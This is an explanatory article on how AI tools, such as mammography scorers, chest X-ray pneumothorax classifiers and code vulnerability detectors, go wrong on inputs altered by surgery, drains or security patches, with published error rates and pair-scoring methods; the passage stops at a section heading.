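# How AI Systems Should Recognize and Handle Inputs Altered by Prior Interventions

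## What a prior intervention is and how it misleads a trained model

AI systems often receive inputs that a person has altered. A screening tool reads X-rays of breasts that a surgeon has operated on, and a bug detector scans functions that a programmer has repaired. Models learn mostly from unaltered inputs, so the patterns they learn can fail on altered ones, often with no sign of the failure in the output.

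*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) presents a typical case from Johns Hopkins. Radiologists there use Transpara, a commercial tool that scores each mammogram (breast X-ray) for cancer risk from 1 to 98. One woman had a scar from an earlier lumpectomy (removal of a breast lump). Transpara circled the site on both views and scored it 53 and 49, within the manufacturer's intermediate-risk range of 43 to 74. The scar was harmless and had not changed since her earlier mammograms.

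The lumpectomy is a prior intervention, a deliberate change to the thing observed, or to its record, before the model received the input. The mammogram is an altered input because its content differs from what it would have been without the operation. The scar is a trace, which is anything an intervention leaves visible in the input. Other traces include a metal clip from a biopsy and a check that a programmer added to fix a flaw. History is information about who did what to the input and when, together with the input's earlier versions. A tool that scores the image alone has only the scar as evidence of the operation. A radiologist who knows about the lumpectomy and pulls up last year's images is doing history-aware inference, which means predicting from the input together with its history.

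### How interventions differ

Some interventions leave a visible trace, such as a scar, but a deletion from a text may not. Turk (2026), in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, removed the entry for an operation from the charts of cancer patients. Such a chart can read like that of a patient who never had surgery. However, other parts of the chart can still imply the operation and may reveal the edit, which Turk lists as a limitation of the method.

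Some prior interventions are recorded and others are not. Version-control software keeps each patch with its author and date, while a doctor's informal impression of a patient's frailty may influence treatment without being entered in the chart. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories* that models trained on records of care can confuse the course of a disease with the behaviour of the clinicians who treated it, and that unrecorded reasons of this kind bias estimates of what another treatment would have done. A record can also exist without reaching the model. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) uses the term *silent environment drift* for changes in databases, ledgers or inboxes between two runs of an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools). The ledger holds the new value, but the agent is not notified and can discover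 that its stored memory is wrong only by querying the live system again.

Finally, interventions differ in timing. Most come before the model first reads the input, but some come after it reads and before it acts. The model then holds stale information, as when a clinic moves a session while an agent is booking it. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) insist on this order of events, so their test software makes the change only after it has served the old value. If the clinic had moved the session before the agent opened the page, the agent would have read the new location, and a wrong booking would need another explanation. Such a change is prior to the action but not to the reading, and the input was correct when it arrived. It belongs with the other prior interventions because the model acts on information that the change has made out of date.

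### Why an altered input is neither noise nor an attack

Research on robustness has mostly studied other kinds of changed input, and its definitions make the difference clear. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tested image classifiers on pictures with added snow, blur or compression artefacts. Their measure of corruption robustness is

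$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\,[P(f(c(x)) = y)].$$

A classifier $f$'s robustness to corruption is measured by how often it still outputs the right answer $y$ for a picture $x$ after a randomly drawn corruption $c$ is applied. For attacks, the usual measure is $\min_{\|\delta\|<b} P(f(x+\delta)=y)$, the accuracy under the worst change $\delta$ that an attacker could choose within a small budget $b$. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the resulting adversarial examples as inputs that stay similar to the original but change the prediction to one the attacker chose.

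In both formulas, $y$ stays the same. A dog in fog is still a dog, so the ideal classifier ignores the fog. But a programmer patches a function to change the correct answer from "vulnerable" to "safe", so a classifier that ignored the patch would be wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a measure that rewards a model for giving the same output before and after a small change. A model with a perfect score on that measure would give a vulnerable function and its patched version the same output, so it would be wrong about one of them. Training a model to ignore small changes may therefore make this problem worse. The surgical scar is a milder case, since the right answer can be "no cancer" with or without the operation, but the scar still explains a distortion that would otherwise be worrying.

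### Four routes to error

A prior intervention can leave traces that resemble what the model is looking for. Surgery can distort breast tissue much as a tumour does, and a gel-based biopsy marker can look like a small mass. The model has correctly learned that distortion suggests cancer, but it applies this pattern even when surgery caused the distortion. Testing before release may miss the error because researchers have largely validated mammography tools on groups with an unusually high share of cancers or on women with no surgery and no markers, as Ambinder and colleagues point out.

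A model can also learn to detect the trace of an intervention instead of the condition it is meant to find, because the two occurred together in training. Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray, so a classifier can learn to find the tube and report the disease. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses an extreme case in which half of the 1,152 training X-rays show both the disease and a drain and half show neither, so a model can label them all correctly without examining the lung. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports the same effect from pen marks around skin lesions.

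The size of this effect varies widely. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier classifier with an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing. With a different model, they found a gap of only 0.840 to 0.812. This smaller gap is unreliable because three of the five "no drain" images they inspected did contain a drain. Where the gap is large, the model does worse on patients whose collapsed lung nobody has treated yet, who most need the alarm.

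In code, an intervention can fix a vulnerability but leave the dangerous statement in place. For example, a programmer may add a length check before an unsafe memory copy and keep the copy itself. Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026), in *SBVUL*, compared 200 vulnerable C and C++ functions with their fixed versions and found that 113 of the fixes left every exploitable statement unchanged. A detector that has learned to recognise the dangerous statement will still find it in the fixed function.

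Finally, a model may answer the version of a question it remembers instead of the one it was given. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 popular riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the solver only has to count the days. Nine models, with extended reasoning switched off, solved 84.9% of the originals and 50.7% of the altered versions. Memory seems to be the cause, because the better a model could recite a riddle from its opening words, the more likely it was to solve the original and fail on the altered version.

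When a model misreads an altered picture, memory of the original is only part of the cause. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on classic optical illusions and on versions altered so that the correct answer flipped. Accuracy fell from 91.72% to 4.45%. When the researchers removed the elements that create the illusion and made the same alteration to what was left, accuracy still fell from 96.55% to 52.24%, so part of the loss comes from difficulty in seeing the change. A test in *BaseRSI* (2026) also suggests that models have trouble seeing such changes. Shown a bird drawn with three legs, closed-source models answered "two" in all 21 runs, across seven levels of reasoning effort. When the researchers gave their own model a more detailed view of the legs, it answered "three" in every run. With stale bookings, an agent also relies on an outdated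 version, but one that comes from its own earlier reading rather than from training.

### The common core in symbols

Write $x$ for the input as the model receives it, $y$ for the right answer (cancer or no cancer, vulnerable or safe) and $h$ for the input's history. A model trained on inputs alone estimates $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of an answer given the input. What the user needs is $P(y \mid x, h)$, the probability given the input and its history. An average connects the two:

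$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(y \mid x, h)\,P(h \mid x).$$

The sum runs over every history that could have produced an input that looks like $x$, and weights each by how common it is among such inputs. Those weights come from the training data, where altered inputs are rare or unlabelled.

Suppose, for illustration, that a certain distortion on a mammogram means cancer in 30% of women without prior surgery and in 2% of women with a surgical scar at that spot. If scars account for 5% of the distortions in the training data, the model learns a probability of 28.6% (0.95 × 30 plus 0.05 × 2). That is nearly right for women without surgery but about 14 times the true probability for women with a scar.

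Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*. Suppose a background variable, such as age or body mass, influences both the disease and the measurement. If the distribution of that variable changes between training and use, the probability of disease given the measurement alone generally changes, while the probability given both the measurement and the variable stays the same. In one simulation, a higher measurement makes disease more likely in one group of patients and less likely in the other. When the group that made up 40% of the training population grows to more than about 80% of patients, a predictor that has only the measurement does worse than chance.

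History can behave differently from age, though. Doctors insert a chest drain because of the disease, and how readily they do so can differ between hospitals. Blaas and colleagues also simulate a variable that is only correlated with the disease, where the strength of the correlation shifts, and adding it can make a predictor less robust than leaving it out. So whether adding $h$ makes a model more robust depends in part on how $h$ came about.

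If nobody recorded $h$, the model can get even the direction of a relationship wrong. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) simulated a hidden variable that affects both input and outcome and differs between environments. The outcome rose with the input within each environment, but a regression on the pooled data showed it falling. Adding an observed variable that carried information about the hidden one improved the predictions. A trace can serve as such a variable when an intervention is unrecorded.

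The formula also distinguishes two failures that look alike from outside. In the first, the input fully reveals the history, so $P(y \mid x, h)$ equals $P(y \mid x)$ and a better model could answer correctly from the input alone. For example, the altered riddle contains the word "Monday", and a patched function often contains its new check. In the second, the intervention left no trace, so two identical inputs can have different right answers. More training on $x$ cannot teach the system to tell them apart, so it has to obtain $h$ from somewhere else or leave the decision to someone who can obtain it.

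### Counting the errors

Suppose a tool screens 1,000 unaltered and 1,000 altered cases, and 20 in each group have the disease. The counts are invented.

| Inputs | Diseased, flagged | Diseased, not flagged | Healthy, flagged | Healthy, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 18 | 2 | 98 | 882 |
| Altered | 18 | 2 | 196 | 784 |

Sensitivity, the share of truly positive cases that the model flags, is 90% (18 of 20) in both rows. The false positive rate, the share of truly negative cases that the model flags, doubles from 10% (98 of 980) to 20% (196 of 980). Positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, drops from about 16% (18 of 116) to about 8% (18 of 214). Anyone who checked only sensitivity would conclude that the tool works equally well on both groups. Researchers who work on code call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision".

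Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. If half of the 1,000 cases are positive, as in a benchmark that pairs every vulnerable function with its patched version, the same 90% sensitivity and 10% false positive rate give a positive predictive value of 90%. Precision on such a benchmark is a poor guide to precision on a codebase in which few functions are vulnerable.

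Overall accuracy can hide the problem completely. GPT-5's two scores on the illusions average about 48%, which makes it look as if the model is guessing when it isn't. A paired test avoids this by showing the model two versions of an input that differ only in the intervention and scoring both answers together. For example, a detector that flags every function gets half of the functions right but fails every pair.

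A system can also defer, which means passing a decision to a person or another process instead of making it. In the altered row of the table, the tool decides 198 cases wrongly. A rule that deferred every altered case would send all 198 to a person, along with 802 over-deferrals, which are cases the tool would have decided correctly.

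## Medical images after surgery, biopsy or implants

Ambinder and colleagues counted such errors in real patients. They took every screening mammogram that Johns Hopkins performed between August 2024 and February 2025, after its radiologists had started using Transpara 1.7.4, and excluded the one in ten that had no output from the tool. That left 24,427 women. They searched the radiologists' reports for keywords and found that 2,647 of the women had had breast surgery (including implants, reductions and lifts as well as lumpectomies), 2,493 had a biopsy clip but no surgery, and 19,287 had neither. About one woman in five had therefore had some procedure.

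A woman counted as a cancer case if a pathologist confirmed breast cancer, and as healthy if no such diagnosis followed within a year. Transpara labels scores of 75 or higher "elevated", which is above its intermediate range. The table gives the results with 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | No procedure | Prior surgery | Biopsy clip only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 164 | 21 | 20 |
| False positive rate, elevated | 2.7% (2.5–2.9) | 5.9% (5.1–6.9) | 6.2% (5.3–7.2) |
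| False positive rate, intermediate or elevated | 35.6% (34.9–36.3) | 47.9% (46.0–49.9) | 47.9% (45.9–49.8) |
| Positive predictive value, elevated | 13.6% (11.1–16.6) | 5.5% (2.9–10.0) | 4.9% (2.5–9.4) |
| Sensitivity, elevated | 49.4% (41.8–57.0) | 42.9% (24.5–63.5) | 40.0% (21.9–61.3) |
| Sensitivity, intermediate or elevated | 92.1% (86.9–95.3) | 90.5% (71.1–97.3) | 90.0% (69.9–97.2) |
| Cancers that the tool marked in the right place | 86.6% (80.5–91.0) | 81.0% (60.0–92.3) | 80.0% (58.4–91.9) |

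The false positive rate at the elevated threshold was more than twice as high in the surgery and clip groups as in women without a procedure. Transpara gave an elevated score to 156 healthy women in the surgery group and 154 in the clip group. At the rate for women without a procedure, those numbers would have been about 71 and 66, so there were roughly 170 extra false alarms in seven months.

Among women with an elevated score, about one in 7 had cancer if they had not had a procedure, compared with one in 18 after surgery and one in 20 with a clip. Radiologists would expect about one in 6 based on the manufacturer's guide. Cancer was almost equally common in the three groups (8.5, 7.9 and 8.0 per 1,000), so the drop in positive predictive value comes mainly from more false alarms.

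The scars and clips themselves may not have caused all the extra false alarms, because the comparison does not adjust for age or breast density. The women who had had surgery were eight years older on average than those without a procedure, and both altered groups more often had dense breasts (63% and 64%, against 55%). Density may contribute, but age is probably not the main cause, since the clip group was only two years older than the women without a procedure and had just as many false alarms as the surgery group.

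In individual images, the tool did react to traces of earlier procedures. It circled a gel-based marker in one woman and scored it 70, and circled a metal clip in another and scored it 72. But these scores, like those for the lumpectomy scar, are in the intermediate range, so they don't explain the elevated scores. Ambinder and colleagues did not check how many of the 310 false alarms with elevated scores were at a scar or a clip.

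They also report that, among women who had a procedure, those with false alarms were older and less often White than those without. This evidence is weak because the breakdown it comes from lists 202 and 192 false alarms, while the main results list 156 and 154.

### Did the tool miss more cancers?

Ambinder and colleagues describe sensitivity as preserved, at about 90%. The tool detected 19 of 21 cancers after surgery and 18 of 20 in women with clips. With so few cancers, the confidence intervals extend down to about 70%, so the data are compatible with a tool that misses three in ten cancers in these women.

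The usual definition of sensitivity is also generous, because it counts a cancer as found whenever the examination's overall score is high enough, even if the tool marked something else. This matters more in an altered breast, because Transpara marks at most two findings on each view. If a woman has a scar, a clip and a small new tumour in the same breast, and the scar and clip score as more suspicious, they take both marks and the tumour gets none. Her radiologist may dismiss the alert because both marks are on things she knows to be harmless, but the examination would still count as a success in the sensitivity figures.

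Ambinder and colleagues suggest that the two-mark limit may be why the tool marked a smaller share of the cancers in altered breasts, but the difference was not statistically significant. One more correctly marked cancer in each altered-breast group would have brought the shares to 86% and 85%, almost level with the reference group. The limit is a plausible flaw in the design, but this study can't show that it led to any missed diagnoses.

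Marks in the wrong place are still a problem, whatever their cause. Across all three groups, 18 women had a cancer that the radiologists did not act on at screening and that was found later. Transpara had given 10 of them an intermediate or elevated score but had marked the cancer in only 3.

### After mastectomy and breast-conserving treatment

Removing a whole breast also alters the input, even if the remaining breast is untouched, because most of the tool's training examples included both breasts. A team led by Jung Min Chang at Seoul National University Hospital tested a commercial tool on 4,184 women who had lost one breast, after a simulation had suggested that the tool could handle one-sided images. According to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI May Improve Cancer Detection After Mastectomy*, this was the first evaluation of AI working alone in such women.

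The tool found 73 of the 111 cancers in the remaining breast, and the radiologists found 61. The tool caught 16 of the 50 that the radiologists missed, and both missed the other 34. But the tool also flagged 8.5% of the healthy women, or about 350 false alarms, while the radiologists flagged 1.9%, or about 80. In *Critical appraisal of standalone AI versus radiologist interpretation in unilateral surveillance mammography*, Oner and Mokbel (2025) put the positive predictive value at 17.3% for the tool and 44.2% for the radiologists.

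Part of that gap may arise because the radiologists could look at each woman's earlier mammograms and the tool could not. Chang notes that most such systems analyse each image in isolation, whereas radiologists routinely compare it with earlier ones to avoid false positives. The choice of threshold may explain another part. The team counted any score of 10 or more as positive, and Oner and Mokbel object that the team neither justified this cut-off nor explored others. A higher cut-off would have produced fewer false alarms and probably found fewer cancers, so the one chosen partly accounts for both the additional cancers found and the additional false alarms.

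The study can't show how surgery affects the tool's error rate, because it compares the tool with radiologists rather than comparing women who have had surgery with women who haven't. The researchers excluded 519 of the 5,018 eligible women because they had had surgery on the remaining breast. Their images would have shown the scars that caused problems for Transpara at Johns Hopkins. Oner and Mokbel criticise the exclusion because surgical changes are common in women with a history of breast cancer.

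Breast-conserving treatment removes the tumour and leaves the rest of the breast, so women who have had it are more directly comparable with the Johns Hopkins surgery group. Sarah Eskreis-Winkler of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center presented a test of the same Transpara version at the RSNA meeting in December 2025. Her team assembled four sets of 200 mammograms: cancers found at screening, cancers missed at screening, healthy women who had not had breast-conserving treatment, and healthy women who had. Transpara gave a high score to 73% of the screen-detected cancers and an intermediate score to another 19%. It gave a high score to 36% of the missed cancers.

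AuntMinnie's *AI's performance in clinical settings may differ from literature* (2025), a news report on the talk, presents the results as a warning, especially for centres that see many women after breast-conserving treatment. But it gives no separate figure for the fourth set, so readers can't tell how often the tool raised false alarms in those women. The study also divided only the healthy women by treatment, so it has no set of cancers in treated breasts from which to estimate how many the tool misses there.

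### How a chest drain became a sign of disease

Classifiers learn to find chest drains instead of collapsed lungs because of how their training images are labeled. A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, often shows on an X-ray only as a fine line where the lung's edge has come away from the chest wall. A doctor inserts a drain to let the air out, and later X-rays show the drain, often while some air remains. The radiologist's report mentions the pneumothorax, and software turns its text into a label for the whole image.

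The label doesn't indicate where the disease is, or that the image contains a drain. Training rewards any feature that predicts the label, and a bright tube is easier to detect than a fine line. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, name two conditions for this shortcut: drains and disease occur together in the training data, and drains have no label of their own.

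Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues at the university hospital in Munich measured the damage in *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent*. They collected 6,434 X-rays of patients lying on their backs, recorded which ones contained drains, and ran CheXNet, an early open classifier trained on about 112,000 public X-rays. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues, 2022) gives the detailed results for patients with a collapse on one side. The two papers share their data, so they count as one piece of evidence. The ranges below cover collapses of different sizes.

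| Patients with a collapsed lung | Patients without one | CheXNet's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No drain | Drain | 0.483–0.593 |
| With and without drain | With and without drain | 0.722–0.818 |
| Drain | No drain | 0.801–0.875 |

CheXNet looked useful when the presence or absence of a drain matched the correct diagnosis, but it was close to guessing when they didn't match, even for collapses wider than 2 centimetres (0.550). A classifier that detected only drains would have scored 1 in the bottom row and 0 in the top row. CheXNet's scores fall between the two, so it had evidently learned something about the lung as well, but the drain had enough influence to cancel that out when the two conflicted.

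Rudolph and colleagues also tested CheXNet on 563 emergency X-rays without tubes. It scored 0.719, compared with 0.889 in its developers' publication and 0.964 for the combined judgement of three radiology residents. New patients in an emergency department have no drain yet, so 0.719 is the relevant figure for them.

### What in-image annotation achieved

One remedy is to show the model where the disease is. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021), people outlined the collapse on the training images, and radiologists checked the outlines. The network then learned to find the lung's detached edge and, at the same time, to decide whether the lung had collapsed. A drain does not help the network find the edge, because the drain lies elsewhere in the image or runs in another direction.

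The team tested the network on 3,062 X-rays. Of the patients with a collapse on one side, 74.9% had a drain, compared with 12.7% of those without a collapse. An intermediate version, trained with outlines for 47% of its positive cases, reached an AUROC of 0.767 when the collapsed lungs had drains and 0.601 when they did not. The final version, trained with outlines for all positive cases, reached 0.892 and 0.831. The gap shrank from 0.166 to 0.061 because performance improved more on patients without drains.

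It is harder to say how much of this came from the outlines, because more than half of the final version's training images came from additional clinical sites, so the data changed along with the annotation. The intermediate version also used outlines, but it scored lower overall (0.726) than the best older algorithm without them (0.778). The final version still had some of the bias, particularly for collapses under 1 centimetre. Rueckel and colleagues suspect this is because many of these collapses were too small to outline and so were left out of training.

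Unlike other remedies, the method does not require anyone to know in advance which trace is misleading the model. An outline of the disease should make the model rely less on a drain, a catheter or something no one has thought of, although the Munich team tested only drains.

Seah and colleagues took the opposite approach and gave the drain its own label. They evaluated Annalise CXR, a commercial product trained to report 124 findings, including drains. Its AUROC for an ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981 across 2,557 studies and 0.986 in those without a drain. At first glance, it did not seem to rely on drains to detect a pneumothorax.

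However, most of the authors worked for the manufacturer, and the test images came from the same population as the training images. The more serious problem is that the authors formed the subgroup by removing every patient with a drain, healthy or not, before recalculating the score. The test therefore never compared an untreated collapsed lung with a healthy lung that had a drain in place, which is the comparison CheXNet failed. The result shows that the product can recognise a collapse without a drain in the image, but not that a drain can no longer mislead it.

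### What newer pneumothorax products do

James Hillis, Keith Dreyer and colleagues later tested the company's triage product on close to 1,000 patients from four US hospitals, with the manufacturer involved in the study's design and funding. According to Radiology Business' *AI triages pneumothorax patients with differentiated diagnoses*, the product detected ordinary pneumothorax with 94% sensitivity and a false positive rate of 8%. But the false positive rate rose above 20% in some groups of patients with rib fractures, air under the skin or signs of chest surgery. The researchers suspect that the product treated these signs as evidence of a collapse, even when the collapse had resolved. This is a milder form of the drain problem, in which signs of past disease and treatment stay in the image after the disease has gone.

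*U.K. group evaluates CE-marked AI tools for pneumothorax accuracy* (Carey, 2025) previews a more recent test, on 394 X-rays, of nine products cleared for the European market. Sensitivity ranged from 54.3% to 92.5%, so a hospital can't assume that its own product behaves like Annalise's. The preview doesn't separate results for patients with and without a drain, so it doesn't isolate the effect of treatment.

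Small collapses also remain hard to detect. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (March 2026), a commercial tool found 97.4% of large collapses and 44.9% of small ones in patients lying on their backs. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (2025) still lists tubes, along with skin folds, as known causes of false alarms, because a model can mistake their lines for the edge of a collapsed lung. A drain can therefore mislead a model by its shape as well as by its association with the disease.

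Software can now detect drains easily. *Review of Artificial Intelligence for Automated Assessment of Lines, Drains, and Airways* (2026) cites a model that does so with an AUROC of 0.99, so the missing measurement is not technically difficult. A hospital could automatically sort its X-rays by whether they show a drain, then test any product it plans to buy with the comparison that CheXNet failed.

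### Brain scans, pacemakers and spinal implants

For other procedures there is less evidence, and much of it consists of single cases. *False Positives in Artificial Intelligence Prioritization Software for Intracranial Hemorrhage Identification* (Cardoso, Adly et al., 2023) describes two patients in Miami. Aidoc's software scans CT images of the head for fresh bleeding and moves suspected cases up the radiologist's list. It raised an alert for each patient after an operation, and the radiologists rejected both alerts.

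The first patient, a 69-year-old man, had just had a pituitary tumour removed through the nose. The software highlighted the site of the operation, where the radiologist saw packing material and some blood but no active bleeding. Some blood is normal there after surgery, but the software had no information about the operation. It also failed to flag what were probably small bleeds in the brain's fluid-filled chambers. An alert can therefore be a false alarm in one place and hide a miss in another, as with the misplaced marks on mammograms.

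The second patient, aged 18, had a brainstem tumour and had just received a shunt to drain fluid. The software highlighted a dense area that was linked to the tumour on a follow-up MRI. This was a false alarm in a postoperative patient, but the operation may have contributed little to it.

Cardoso and colleagues also cite a study in which postoperative scans made up as much as 24% of the false positives from such software. That figure alone doesn't show whether the software has a higher false positive rate on postoperative scans. If they also made up 24% of all the scans without bleeding, the rate would be the same for them as for other scans. To find out, one also needs the number of postoperative scans that the software correctly left unflagged.

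In a case report in *Emergency Radiology*, Fulvio Cacciapuoti of Antonio Cardarelli Hospital in Italy and colleagues describe an 81-year-old man who had just received a pacemaker when chest X-ray software flagged a collapsed right lung. The team doubted the alert but ordered more imaging to be safe, and found no collapse. The pacemaker was on the left. Implantation causes a collapsed lung in about 1% to 2% of patients, but on the side where the doctor punctures the vein, according to RT Medical, a company blog that retells the case.

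This case differs from the scars and drains because nothing suggests that the pacemaker produced the suspicious pattern. A skin fold could have produced it in a patient of this age. Whatever the software reacted to, the history would have helped because it made a right-sided collapse unlikely. An image-only tool can't make that adjustment, even if it detects the pacemaker perfectly, unless it also has information about what pacemakers do. We can't estimate from one case how often this happens, and journals are more likely to publish a striking failure than a routine success.

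Metal spinal implants distort the image around them, and developers can train a tool specifically to cope with this. In *AI struggles with external spinal implant scans*, Yesil (2026) describes a tool that greatly reduced such errors on X-rays from the developers' own data but did not show the same improvement on data from elsewhere. Yesil concludes that clinics cannot yet automate the follow-up of these patients. The good results for Annalise CXR without drains may not hold elsewhere either, since the team has not yet repeated that test on an outside population.

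### Why missed disease is harder to measure than false alarms

Most of these studies point to extra false alarms, partly because false alarms are easy to count. Healthy people far outnumber sick ones in screening, so even a modest study of women who have had surgery includes thousands in whom a false positive can occur. At Johns Hopkins, the false positive rate after surgery is based on 2,626 women and the sensitivity on 21. The drain studies are the exception, because the Munich team had 394 X-rays of a collapsed lung without a drain, enough to show that CheXNet missed collapsed lungs in untreated patients.

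The Johns Hopkins data contain one hint that altered breasts hide cancers from radiologists, though not necessarily from the tool. With Transpara's output, the radiologists did not call back 8 of the 41 women who had cancer and a previous procedure (20%), compared with 10 of the 164 who had cancer and no procedure (6%). Extra MRI scans may explain this difference. Half of the 18 missed cancers were found on such scans of women at high risk, and if women with a previous procedure have them more often, doctors will find more of the cancers that screening missed in those women. Still, the tool's sensitivity of 90% does not guarantee that radiologists using it will detect as many cancers, since they detected only 80% in women with a previous procedure.

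Studies make the shortage worse when they exclude women who have had earlier procedures. The Seoul team excluded one in ten eligible women because they had had surgery on the remaining breast. Earlier validation studies of mammography tools often excluded both women with biopsy markers and women who had had surgery. This is understandable, since a more uniform group makes it easier to see how the tool handles ordinary tissue. But at Johns Hopkins, the same rule would have excluded 21% of the women on whom the hospital was using the tool.

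Collecting a large enough sample to fill the gap is feasible. Estimating a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points requires around 140 cancers. At 7.9 cancers per 1,000 examinations, that means about 17,500 mammograms of women who have had breast surgery. Johns Hopkins collected 2,647 in seven months, so it would need almost four years on its own. Four hospital systems of its size could collect enough in about a year.

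## Code that has already been patched

Repairs are easier to study in software than in mammography. Doctors almost never have images of the same breast with and without its scar, so studies of mammography tools compare different women. Version-control systems keep the code from before and after a security fix, so researchers can give a detector both versions of a function and see whether its answer changes. Often the answer stays the same, and even the best detector in a 2026 comparison flagged more than half of the repaired functions.

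### What a security patch changes

This C function stores a user's name:

```c
void save_name(const char *input, size_t len) {
    char name[32];
    memcpy(name, input, len);
    /* ... */
}
```

The variable `name` has room for 32 bytes, and `memcpy` copies `len` bytes into it whether they fit or not. If a user sends 100 bytes, the last 68 overwrite neighbouring memory, which can crash the program or let an attacker take control of it. A typical fix adds one line:

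```c
void save_name(const char *input, size_t len) {
    char name[32];
    if (len > sizeof(name)) return;
    memcpy(name, input, len);
    /* ... */
}
```

Overlong input no longer reaches the copy. The new line shows that the code was patched, but the `memcpy` line, which a pattern-matching detector looks for, is unchanged.

The detector has to compare the limit in the check with the size of the buffer, rather than clear every function that contains a check. If the programmer had written `len > 64`, the function would look repaired and still overflow.

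Many real fixes are of this kind. In the 200 pairs that Pinzger and colleagues studied, more than half of the patches did not change the exploitable statements, and 58 only inserted code.

### Why researchers score pairs

Those 200 pairs come from PrimeVul, a collection that Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, assembled from 755 software projects. It contains 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 harmless ones. It also contains 5,480 pairs of a vulnerable function and its patched version, which share at least 80% of their text.

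Ordinary accuracy means little on such a collection. Only 695 of the 25,911 functions in the full test set are vulnerable, so a detector that labels everything safe is right 97.3% of the time. StarCoder2, which Ding and colleagues trained on PrimeVul, was right 97.0% of the time. On the pairs, it labeled both versions correctly in only 2.3% of cases and labeled both safe in 88.3%.

A detector can get both versions of a pair right, flag both, clear both, or get both wrong. One that flags each function at random with 50% probability gets 25% of the pairs right.

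*Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got 6.2% and 12.9% of the pairs right in the tests by Ding and colleagues, compared with 22.7% for random guessing. These results are dated, but they show how to interpret pair scores. Getting a pair right requires different answers for the two versions. Random guessing often produces them, whereas a model tends to give the same answer to two nearly identical texts. GPT-4 flagged both versions in 54% of the pairs.

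Subtracting the reversed pairs from the correct ones gives a fairer measure, on which a coin scores zero. The result equals the difference between two flag rates:

$$\text{correct} - \text{reversed} = \text{vulnerable flagged} - \text{patched flagged}.$$

This holds because pairs in which the detector flags both versions count equally towards the two rates on the right and cancel out. The difference ("the gap" below) lets us compare studies that don't report results by pair.

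Even a perfect detector would fail some PrimeVul pairs, because some of the labels are wrong. Ding and colleagues checked samples of the functions labelled vulnerable and found that 86% or 92% of the labels were correct, depending on the labelling method. If a function labelled vulnerable was actually harmless, the correct answer for both versions is "safe", but the benchmark counts that as a failure.

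### What current models achieve

Pinzger and colleagues tested four models between August and October 2026. Their system, SBVUL, divides the work between two agents. The first reads the function, can search the rest of the project's code, and lists statements that an attacker might exploit. The second receives this list, traces where the data come from and what checks they pass through, and marks each statement as confirmed, ruled out or uncertain. SBVUL flags the function if the second agent confirms at least one statement. Neither agent has access to the commit history.

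| Model | Vulnerable flagged | Patched flagged | Gap (points) | Both versions flagged | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 | 41.5% | 23.0% | 18.5 | 18.0% | 23.5% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 58.5% | 37.0% | 21.5 | 32.5% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 83.5% | 60.5% | 23.0 | 54.0% | 29.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 93.5% | 54.0% | 39.5 | 51.5% | 42.0% |

Anthropic's Opus 5.5, run at the highest reasoning setting tested on all 200 pairs, was clearly the best. It missed only 13 of the 200 vulnerable functions and got 42.0% of the pairs right. VulTriage, the best earlier system in the comparison, got 33.8% right on the full set of 435 test pairs. Another system, Phoenix, has a reported score of 64.4%, but it infers what the code should do from both versions in the pair and the commit message, so its input already contains the answer.

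SBVUL's first agent hardly distinguishes vulnerable functions from patched ones. With Opus 5.5, it listed 4.3 suspicious statements per vulnerable function and 4.8 per patched one. Most of the distinction comes from the second agent, which confirmed about half of the listed statements in vulnerable functions and 29% of those in patched functions. But one wrong confirmation is enough to flag a patched function, and with almost five candidates per function, the agent has many chances to make one.

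Half of the functions in this test are vulnerable, and SBVUL's precision with Opus 5.5 is 63%. Pinzger and colleagues also calculate the precision if only 3% were vulnerable, as in PrimeVul as a whole. Among 1,000 functions, SBVUL would flag 28 of the 30 vulnerable ones and about 524 (54%) of the 970 safe ones. Precision would be 28 out of 552, or about 5%, so a developer would have to inspect about 20 flagged functions to find one vulnerability.

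This calculation assumes that SBVUL flags ordinary safe functions as often as patched ones. It probably flags them less often, because most safe functions look less like vulnerable code than patched functions do. Pinzger and colleagues plan to test ordinary functions next.

### High recall without discrimination

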